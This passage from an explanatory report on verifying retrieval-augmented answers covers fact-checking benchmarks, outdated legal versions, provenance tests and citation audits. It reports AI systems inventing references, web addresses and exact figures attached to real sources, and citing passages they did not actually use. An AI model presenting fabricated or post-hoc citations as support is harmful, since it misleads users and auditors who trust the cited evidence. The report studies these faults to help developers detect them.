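| One fast model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9 |
| The other fast model alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3 |

GauntletScore's 79.5 matches the best published score. The slower model did about as well alone, scoring 79.6 on a sample of 2,992 claims where GauntletScore scored 80.0, a gap that could be due to chance. Combining the three models therefore may not have made the verdicts more accurate than those of the strongest one, although it did make them easier to inspect. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, have kept its rules private but released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

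GauntletScore had its largest lead on multi-sentence summaries of full-length news articles, where it scored 76.5 and the next best system scored 70.1. These summaries are mostly right with one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped, and reading them sentence by sentence helped isolate it. The set has only 57 unsupported claims, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them. It was too strict on claims from Wikipedia, passing 71 percent of the supported ones, while one of the fast models passed 88 percent.

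Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are supported. One of the 11 datasets, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore passed 84.9 percent of the supported claims and rejected 90.8 percent of the unsupported ones. It rejected about 2,280 supported claims and 1,152 unsupported ones, so two thirds of its rejections were mistakes.

### A checker that works on one dataset may fail on another

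A developer can't tell from an average over 11 datasets which checker will work on their own documents. Ding and colleagues tested whether a scorer that does well on one dataset also does well on others. They ran eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had marked whether cited evidence supports an answer. To pass, a scorer had to do about as well as the best one on each dataset, and none of the eight did. The table gives the AUROC of five scorers on two of the datasets.

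| Scorer | Short claims | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in common | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Entailment model trained on general text | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Entailment model trained on fact-checking data | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on short claims but no better than guessing on one set of long answers, where counting shared words worked well. Doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference. Answer length alone does not explain the failure, because the same model was the best scorer on another set of long answers, with 0.80.

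Ding and colleagues also tested choosing a scorer by its past results. They picked the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets and used it on the fourth. Its AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck reduced the gap to 0.044. An LLM judge avoided the collapse on long answers, but it was not the best on every dataset, cost about 100 times as much and gave varying verdicts.

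Some material is hard for every checker. None of the eight scorers got above 0.62 on ExpertQA, a collection of questions written by specialists. The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact have balanced accuracies of about 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. MiniCheck is a reasonable starting point, but a developer still has to test it on a labeled sample of the product's own answers.

### How often current models add unsupported material

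Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard of how often models add claims their source does not support. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, with an instruction to use only the article. Vectara keeps the articles private. Its own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count against a model, but the leaderboard shows how often it answered.

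Hobbs and Hinson quote results from October 22, 2026, in which HHEM flagged between 6.5 and 19.2 percent of the summaries by the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models did not always do better. HHEM flagged 12.1 percent of the summaries by Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

These figures are shares of summaries, not of claims. If each claim independently had a 1 percent chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims would contain at least one such claim

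1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 percent of the time. A rate of 10 percent could therefore mean that about one claim in a hundred lacks support. An unsupported claim may also be true.

The rates also depend on HHEM, which makes mistakes. Vectara sells both this detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and three universities, discusses HHEM's limits and presents an LLM judge called FaithJudge. The leaderboard covers only part of what a RAG system does. Each model gets one article that contains the material it needs, whereas a support assistant has to find the right page among thousands.

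### When the document is outdated, wrong or in conflict with another

Suppose a French company asks for the standard corporate tax rate for a financial year that began on January 1, 2018. The answer is 33⅓ percent. The rate has since fallen in steps, to 25 percent from 2022, but the rule has always been in Article 219 of the tax code. A RAG system that stores only the current code will find the right article, but not the version that applied in 2018. The retrieved text supports the wrong answer, "25 percent", so a tool that checks answers against the retrieved text may pass it.

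Cymbler and colleagues built a test called FiscalQA Pro to measure this fault. It has 209 questions about tax rules that have changed and a collection of 32,436 versions of articles. The versions date from 1938 to 2031, because some rules that are already law have yet to take effect. Eleven models answered the questions with different documents.

| What the model received | Right article and right value |
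|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| Five articles found by search, in the versions for the date in the question | 98.3% |
| The right article in the version for that date | 99.1% |

The low scores largely result from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered correctly from memory in four attempts. For 208 of the 209, the current article does not contain the right value, so a model that relies on it has almost no chance. The 2.7 percent therefore does not estimate how legal assistants do on ordinary questions. The high scores are more informative, because they show that models of very different sizes can answer these questions once they have the right version. Finding that version may be harder in other settings, since 84 percent of the questions named the article.

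Two versions of an article often differ by a single number, so a search based on similarity can hardly tell them apart, and better matching of meanings would not solve this. The successful system stores the dates between which each version applied and selects the version by date.

Always using the newest document fails on these questions, and the date of the question can be misleading too. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the applicable version of a law generally depends on when the relevant events happened. A dispute that begins after the law changes may still fall under the old version. Similarly, the right manual for a laptop is the one for its installed firmware, which may not be the latest.

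A developer can help the support checker detect such errors by including dates in both the answer and the retrieved document. "The rate is 25 percent" follows from the current article, but "The rate for 2018 was 25 percent" does not follow from an article marked "in force since 2022". Cymbler and colleagues graded each reply by searching it for the correct article number and value. They did not use an LLM judge because it might share the models' bias toward current law.

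Retrieved documents may also contradict each other. One page of a shop's website might allow returns for 30 days and another for 14. If a checker compares the claim with each page and keeps the highest support score, the reply "30 days" will pass. The checker should look for contradictions in every retrieved passage, even after finding support. The developer also needs a rule for which document takes priority. A sensible rule is to prefer the page that applies to the user's product and date, then the one from the department responsible for the policy. If the conflict remains, the reply should mention both versions.

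If the only available document is wrong, comparing an answer with it will not reveal the error. Finding the error requires outside evidence or, for a repair, checking whether it worked.

### Testing whether the model used the documents

A retrieved passage can fully support a claim even if the model generated the claim from what it learned in training and didn't use the passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a substitution test to measure provenance, meaning where a claim came from.

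1. Ask a question and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. See which value comes back. The false value means that the model used the passages, and the original value means that it answered from memory.

When the researchers changed the passages to say that the first iPhone came out in 1967, the model repeated the false year. But when they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. The researchers left out values that also appeared in the question, because the model could have copied them from there.

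| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 15.7% |

These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For the table, the researchers moved most dates by 18 to 40 years. When they moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 8.5 percent for the 14-billion one. A model is right to reject an implausible date, such as 1967 for the iPhone, so the lower figures are closer to what a developer wants to know. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model did better still by giving both the false value from the passages and the one from its training, and warning that the source might be wrong.

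The test has other limits. It covers only claims that contain a number, and the researchers discarded 19 to 24 percent of the cases because the second answer contained neither value. All the models are old and small. Within the Qwen family the rate rose with size, but these results don't show whether it keeps rising in models far larger than 14 billion parameters. Larger models know more, but they may also be better at following an instruction to use the documents.

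### Why the entailment models failed

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect which answers came from memory, using four entailment models. None did clearly better than guessing, and the average AUROC was 0.53. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written, so the support check passes.

That explanation fits normal use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but not this experiment, where the edited passages contradict the answers from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passages contained the claimed value in none of the 35 answers from memory, but in 96.5 percent of the other cited answers. A good support checker should have rejected those 35 claims, and a simple text search for the number would have found the mismatch. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how badly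 small entailment models handle changed numbers than about support checking in general. The researchers did not test an LLM judge.

Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages gave a better signal, with an average AUROC of 0.79. If the passages hardly change the probabilities, the model could probably have produced the number without them. But that doesn't mean it relied on memory for its answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, and in 191 of those it still followed the edited text.

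The signal is too weak to justify warning users about individual answers. If missing an answer from memory is c times as bad as giving a false warning, warnings are worthwhile only when the share of them that are correct is greater than 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 0.5, and the highest share for any model was 0.45.

### Why an earlier estimate was higher

Wallat and colleagues (2025) reported that 12 to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalized, meaning that the model wrote the answer first and attached a source afterwards. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then asked the question again to see whether the citation moved to that passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated this planting test with better controls.

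In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

| | Substitution test | Planting test |
|---|---|---|
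| What changes | A value, in every passage that has it | A few of the answer's words appear in an uncited passage |
| Sign of a problem | The original value comes back | The citation moves to the altered passage |
| What it measures | Whether the value came from the model's memory | Whether matching words can attract the citation |
| Rates | 1.2 to 15.7% | 12 to 57% in the 2025 study, 2.9 to 14.8% in the repeat |

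The two methods can disagree about the same answer. A model might take a fact from one passage but cite another because its wording is closer. The planting test would reveal a problem, while the substitution test would correctly show that the model used the documents. According to Abbas and colleagues, the upper end of the 2025 range also comes from a setup designed to provoke the behavior, so it does not estimate how common the behavior is.

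Khan and Bhuyan's rates are for one 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of questions. They were 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent on three sets based on Wikipedia and 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. The researchers calculated how much of each rate the planted words had caused:

effect = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

This correction matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited such passages 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. With the planted words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, so the planted words made those citations less common even though the rate remained high.

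Abbas and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own method. They had first replaced values in the passages' text but not in their titles, so a model could still get the correct year from a title. Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

Even with controls, the planting test does not prove that the original citation was false, because the altered cartoon summary does contain part of the answer and a hurried person might cite it too. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which examines the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda"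 in a question about its capital, and less on the model's internal representation of the answer. Strengthening the parts involved in citing produced more than 90 percent of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering are therefore partly separate processes, at least in that model.

Training a model by rewarding correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents trained from it this way. Two had about the same rates as the original, and the third was slightly worse.

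### When provenance matters

Most users only need a retrieved passage that supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. Someone who wants a full charge needs steps that work, and a current manual page containing those steps is good evidence that they do. The manual's writers did not rely on the model, so the page is a second source. Abbas and colleagues' argument that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce therefore goes too far when the question is whether the claim is true. The main danger is that the model cites the one passage that agrees with its memory and ignores others that disagree, which is another reason to check all the retrieved passages for contradictions.

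Provenance matters when the documents may differ from what the model learned in training. If an assistant answers questions about prices from its training, its replies will look well supported until the prices change. Provenance also matters when the system must use only approved documents, as in a hospital, or when an auditor needs to know what a decision was based on. No method can yet reliably determine the provenance of a single answer, so the developer should run substitution tests on a sample before launch and after every change of model.

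### Checking the charging answer against the maker's documents

As an invented example, suppose the search returned three passages. The manual says, "Battery care stops charging at 80 percent. Turn it off in the power app or in the firmware menu." A release note says, "Version 2 removes battery care from the firmware menu." A support page says, "If charging problems continue, install the latest firmware."

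| Statement | Result of the support check | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| S1: a setting limits the charge | Supported by the manual | Nothing |
| S2: switch it off in the power app | Supported by the manual | Nothing |
| S3: same setting in the firmware menu | Supported by the manual, contradicted by the release note | Find out which firmware version the laptop has |
| S4: if that fails, update the firmware | Supported by the support page | Check that an update exists for this model |
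| S5: the limit slows ageing | Not supported, because no passage mentions ageing | Add a document that covers it, or leave S5 out |

S6 is a preference, so the check leaves it out. The answer as a whole is not grounded, even if outside evidence shows that S5 is true.

To test whether the reply comes from the retrieved documents, the developer could replace "power app" with "device app" throughout them and ask again. If the reply still says "power app", the model would probably also miss a real change to the manual. Changing "80 percent" would not work, because the user's question contains that figure.

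## Checking citations

A support check compares a reply with passages that the developer already has. Many assistants also cite their sources so that readers can make the comparison themselves. A citation can be wrong even when the right evidence was available, for instance if the model cited the wrong page.

A citation audit has six steps.

1. Find out whether the source exists. Look up the title, author or case name in a catalogue, and make sure that all the details belong to the same work.
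2. Open the link.
3. See whether the page is about the subject of the statement.
4. See whether the page supports the statement.
5. Decide whether the source suits the subject. A marketing blog may state a medical fact correctly and still be a poor source for it.
6. List the statements that need a citation but have none.

A program can do most of the first two steps. LLM judges often do the other steps, although the fifth also needs a rule about which kinds of source suit which subjects. The sixth step starts from the statements in the answer, because a developer who only follows the links won't notice where citations are missing.

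### Precision, recall and thoroughness

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their own citations. Both became common after the 2023 benchmark ALCE. Recall is still the main measure in newer work such as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026).

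Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Their method uses two grids of statements against sources. One grid marks the sources that the report cites for each statement, and the other marks the sources that actually support it. Two measures compare the grids:

citation accuracy = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked in the citation grid

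citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked in the support grid

Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the systems they tested.

The charging answer makes a small example.

| Statement | Cites | Manual supports it? | Support page supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: a setting limits the charge | Nothing | Yes | No |
| S2: switch it off in the power app | Nothing | Yes | No |
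| S3: same setting in the firmware menu | Manual | Yes | No |
| S4: if that fails, update the firmware | Support page | No | Yes |
| S5: the limit slows ageing | Support page | No | No |

Two of the three citations are right, so precision and citation accuracy are both 2/3. Two of the five statements have full support from their own citations, so recall is 2/5. The support columns contain four "Yes" entries and the answer cites two of them, so thoroughness is 2/4. If the assistant cited both documents for every statement, thoroughness would rise to 1 and recall to 4/5, but precision would fall to 4/10. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of wrong citations and one of missing ones.

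Some statements need two sources. For example, "The manual puts the setting in the firmware menu, but version 2 removes it" needs both the manual and the release note. The two sources together support the statement, so it counts toward recall. A checker that judges each source separately would fail both citations.

None of these measures shows whether a statement is true. S3 can have a correct citation and still be out of date.

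### Sources that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that, in 2025 alone, 146,932 references were to works that do not exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, so a familiar name is no evidence that a reference is real.

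In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. To confirm that a source exists, the checker has to find it in a catalogue or database that the model did not write, because a model asked for the source's text can invent that too.

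The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database in which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin records court decisions about such filings. The entry also lists seven misrepresented decisions and a false quotation. Looking up case names would not reveal those errors, since a real decision may not support the argument.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's count rose from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 2,334 by November 23. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and considers the total small. The recent counts may still grow as he finds more decisions.

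The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented references. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It also doesn't count AI-assisted filings that were correct.

Hobbs and Hinson note that in September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the proposal also covered legal analysis and applied to people representing themselves. Penalties could include fines, removal of the filing from the record and dismissal of the appeal. The Fifth Circuit had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

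Henderson (2026) reported on November 25, in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, that the Tenth Circuit has adopted a rule requiring human review of filings that use AI. A court can require lawyers to do this review because it can punish them if they don't. The user of a support assistant has no such duty, so the developer has to do the checking.

### Links that do not open

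Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to see whether the page had once existed. If the request failed and there was no archived copy, the researchers classed the address as invented. Five of the systems appear below.

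| System | Did not open | No archived copy either |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses did not open and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that once existed, which suggests that the agent found them through an outdated search index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, so the model may have written those addresses without retrieving the pages. A more current index would help with old pages, and a rule that the model may cite only addresses it has fetched would help with invented ones.

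Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds, but they acknowledge that their method can also overcount, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as invented. They also conclude that research agents invent addresses more often than ordinary search assistants, at 10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent. That difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than the average for the ordinary assistants.

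The rate also depends on the subject. In a second test with 168,021 addresses, 4.0 percent of the links in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about mathematics failed to open, compared with 17.4 percent in its answers about health care. An average over all subjects could therefore hide a high failure rate in the subject that matters most to a product.

Dead links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown classes 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which does not fit the 0.6 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept returning addresses that had already failed.

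The checker could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the final links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 89 percent led to a live page or to one that blocked only the program. A developer should therefore not delete a citation just because a program could not open it.

A model can also replace a dead link with a working one that is unrelated to the statement. The experiment measured only whether the links opened, so corrected links still need the later steps of the audit.

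### Working links that do not support the statement

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested reports by 14 models acting as research agents. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. An LLM judge then decided whether each page was on the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows five of the models.

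| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models the researchers call frontier models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on the subject. Between 39 and 77 percent of pages supported the statement, depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced these models, but a reader who opens a link and sees a relevant title still has little evidence that the page supports the statement.

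Part of the shortfall may come from how Onweller and colleagues counted. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph opens with the model's own conclusion and ends with a cited figure, the cited page has to support both. The judge also fails a statement if the page does not mention it or if the evidence is inconclusive, so a failure does not mean the page contradicts the statement. Because the judge checks one source at a time, a statement that needs two sources fails on both.

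The judge may also have missed evidence on the page. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not say whether the support check had the same limit. If it did, evidence further down a long page would count as absent. That would lower every score, but would not easily explain Claude Opus 4.5's 29-point lead over GPT-5.4 unless the two models cite pages of very different lengths. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it.

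The test may also have used fewer questions than the 130 the paper describes. Three models produced reports with valid citations for 83.3, 96.7 and 16.7 percent of questions. No whole number out of 130 gives those percentages, but 25, 29 and 5 out of 30 do. If each model was tested on only 30 questions, small differences between models mean little.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. When the models searched more, the sources they cited supported their claims less often.

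| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, statements supported | Claude Opus 4.6, statements supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The support rate fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

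A fall is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The paper gives no sample sizes for these rows, and some may be tiny. The first GPT-5.4 figure equals 11 out of 14, and the first Claude figure could be 4 out of 5. The results also fit poorly with the main test, where the frontier models averaged 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 scored only 17 to 37 percent at 70 to 150 calls.

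The statements probably also change with the number of searches. After two searches, a model may write a short report with a few general statements. After 150, it has more dates and figures to include, which are harder to support. Comparing only the statements that appear in both reports would show whether the extra searching caused the errors.

### Sources that do not suit the subject

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An LLM judge scored 761,495 of the resulting citations from 1 to 5 on three properties, with a 1 or 2 counting as a failure. Fidelity is how well the model's sentence reflects the cited page. Suitability is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog, for example, may be credible enough for cooking but not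 for medicine. Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits the question, which rules out an advertisement as the source for a neutral fact.

Fidelity failed for 30.6 percent of the citations, suitability for 27.1 percent and alignment for 5.1 percent. If the failures were independent, the share of citations failing all three would be

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0042

or 0.42 percent, which is what Seo and colleagues found. A citation that passes the support check may therefore still come from an unsuitable source.

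No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. Claude Haiku had the fewest fidelity failures, at 12.3 percent, but 30.1 percent of its citations came from unsuitable sources. GPT-5 took far more of its citations from official institutions, and only 8.0 percent of its citations failed on suitability, but 42.3 percent failed on fidelity. Models from the same provider tended to cite similar kinds of sources, which suggests that the search engine behind a model influences suitability more than the model does. A developer may therefore improve suitability more by restricting the search to approved sites than by switching to a larger model.

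All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of those citations failed on fidelity. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of those citations failed. A grader that looked only at the conclusions would have rated all the answers equally.

Seo and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which companies have an interest in influencing readers, so these rates do not describe questions in general. They could fetch only 58 percent of the cited addresses, and forum pages were the most likely to be missing, so they argue that the true failure rates are higher. That is reasonable for suitability, since forums are often unsuitable, but the missing pages could have raised or lowered the fidelity rate. The judge's decisions agreed well with the majority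 of three people, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 on samples of 200 items.

The study also complicates the finding about research depth, because it suggests that the number of citations in an answer is a poor guide to their quality. Answers with more than twenty citations had fewer fidelity failures than answers with one to five (28.2 percent compared with 33.7) but more suitability failures (31.7 percent compared with 22.4). This may be partly due to which models cite most. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer and had few fidelity failures. But of two Perplexity models compared, the one that reasons before answering gave half as many citations and had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for the other.

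### Missing citations and where the errors begin

Hirsch and colleagues find missing citations by asking an LLM judge whether each sentence needs a citation and which of the report's citations belong to it. In the charging answer, S1 and S2 need citations, but S6 does not because it is a preference.

The researchers applied this check to three open-source research agents that divide the work among several models. Searchers fetch and condense web pages, researchers write notes from them, and an orchestrator puts together the final report. In one system, MS-Agent, a separate reporter writes the chapters.

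For each sentence without full support, the method starts with the model that wrote the final report and compares the sentence with the text that model received. There are four possible mistakes:

- The received text does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on received text that had no citation.
- The received text had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has some citations but lacks others that it needs.

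If the judge finds none of these, the method goes back to the model that supplied the text and repeats the test.

| System | Citation recall | Errors attributed to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100.0% |

In AI-Q, about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were statements that its input did not support. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes. Some of its reports cited internal note numbers, which readers cannot look up. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and 95 percent of the errors in its reports were unsupported statements. Often the orchestrator invented an exact figure and attached it to a real source.

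The method may attribute too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a sentence, it counts the error only against the orchestrator. In AI-Q, 71 percent of the researchers' sampled sentences contained a mistake, yet the method attributed only 15 percent of the errors in the final reports to the researchers. Some of the faulty sentences never reached a report, but stopping at the first mistake probably explains part of the gap. The judge is also imperfect, matching people's labels for 76 percent of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q.

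The results suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, and the other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from about 65 to 70 percent. The extracts raised precision from 88 to 94 percent, and the instruction raised it to 91. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be due to chance, but both changes are easy enough to be worth trying.

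### Why the rates differ

Published failure rates for citations run from 3 to 93 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses | The page does not open and has no archived copy | 3 to 13% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations whose page the researchers could fetch | The page does not support the sentence, or the sentence distorts it | 12 to 45% |
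| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | The source does not support the statement | 20 to 60% |
| Onweller and colleagues, frontier models | Pairs of a statement and a source | The page contradicts or omits the statement, or the judge is uncertain | 23 to 61% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Their own citations do not fully support them, or they have none | 41 to 93% |

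The lowest rates are for a fault that a program can detect without reading the page. The highest rates are for three open-source agents and include sentences with no citation. Even the three studies with rates in between differ in their questions, models and judges, so their ranges do not show whether one group of systems is better than another.

A failure rate for whole answers will be higher still. Seo and colleagues mention an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, in which up to 90 percent of medical answers lacked full support. Such an answer may have only one bad citation. In their own data, 13.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but 62.9 percent of its answers had at least one such failure. If failures were independent and every answer had the average 12.7 citations, the figure would be

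1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 0.83

or 83 percent. The actual figure is lower, probably because the failures cluster in certain answers and the number of citations varies.

The result of a citation check also depends on which version of the page is used. Onweller and colleagues fetched each page again after the model had written its report, so a changed page could make a correct citation look wrong. Hirsch and colleagues compared the reports with the text stored in each system's log. The log is better evidence of whether the model used its sources properly, while a new visit shows what a reader will find. A developer who stores a copy of each cited page can check the citation against both the copy and the current page.

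### Do readers open the sources?

Most readers do not seem to check citations. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rarely opened the cited pages. They also cite two studies, *Citations and trust in LLM generated responses* (2025) and *Search Arena* (2026), as evidence that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not the sources support it. If so, adding citations can increase trust in a wrong answer. And if few readers check, a developer cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the citations are good.

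People also skip the check even when a mistake could embarrass them. Hobbs and Hinson describe a message that AI drafted for their own company, which sells a fact-checking tool. The message credited a lawyer with winning a case he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before the message went out.

In a test by Rao and colleagues, Gemini's research agent gave an average of 113 web addresses per report. A reader who spent two minutes on each would need almost four hours to check them all.

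Quoting the exact passage beside each statement lets the reader compare the two without searching a whole page. A program can also check that the quoted words appear in the source. Anthropic has a feature that returns citations with the exact position of the passage in the document. Extracts also seem more reliable than summaries. In AI-Q, 96 percent of the extracts were faithful to their source, while 29 percent of the researchers' sentences were free of mistakes.

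An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out a condition in the next sentence, so the link should open the page at the quoted passage. The date and version of the document should also be visible. Each citation should come right after the statement it supports, because a citation at the end of a paragraph leaves readers guessing how much of the paragraph it covers.

### Repairing the citations in the charging answer

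All the sources in the charging answer exist. Suppose that both links also open. The manual and the support page come from the laptop's maker, so they are suitable sources for S1 to S4. The remaining faults need four repairs.

| Statement | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | No citation | Cite the manual and quote "Turn it off in the power app" |
| S3 | The manual supports it, but a release note contradicts it for version 2 | Cite both documents and state which versions have the menu entry |
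| S4 | None | Quote "install the latest firmware" from the support page |
| S5 | The support page does not mention ageing | Cite a battery test that does, or leave S5 out |

For S5, the maker's claim that the limit protects the battery would be acceptable evidence of what the setting is for. An independent test would be better evidence of whether it works, because the maker has an interest in the answer.

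## Judging subjective tasks

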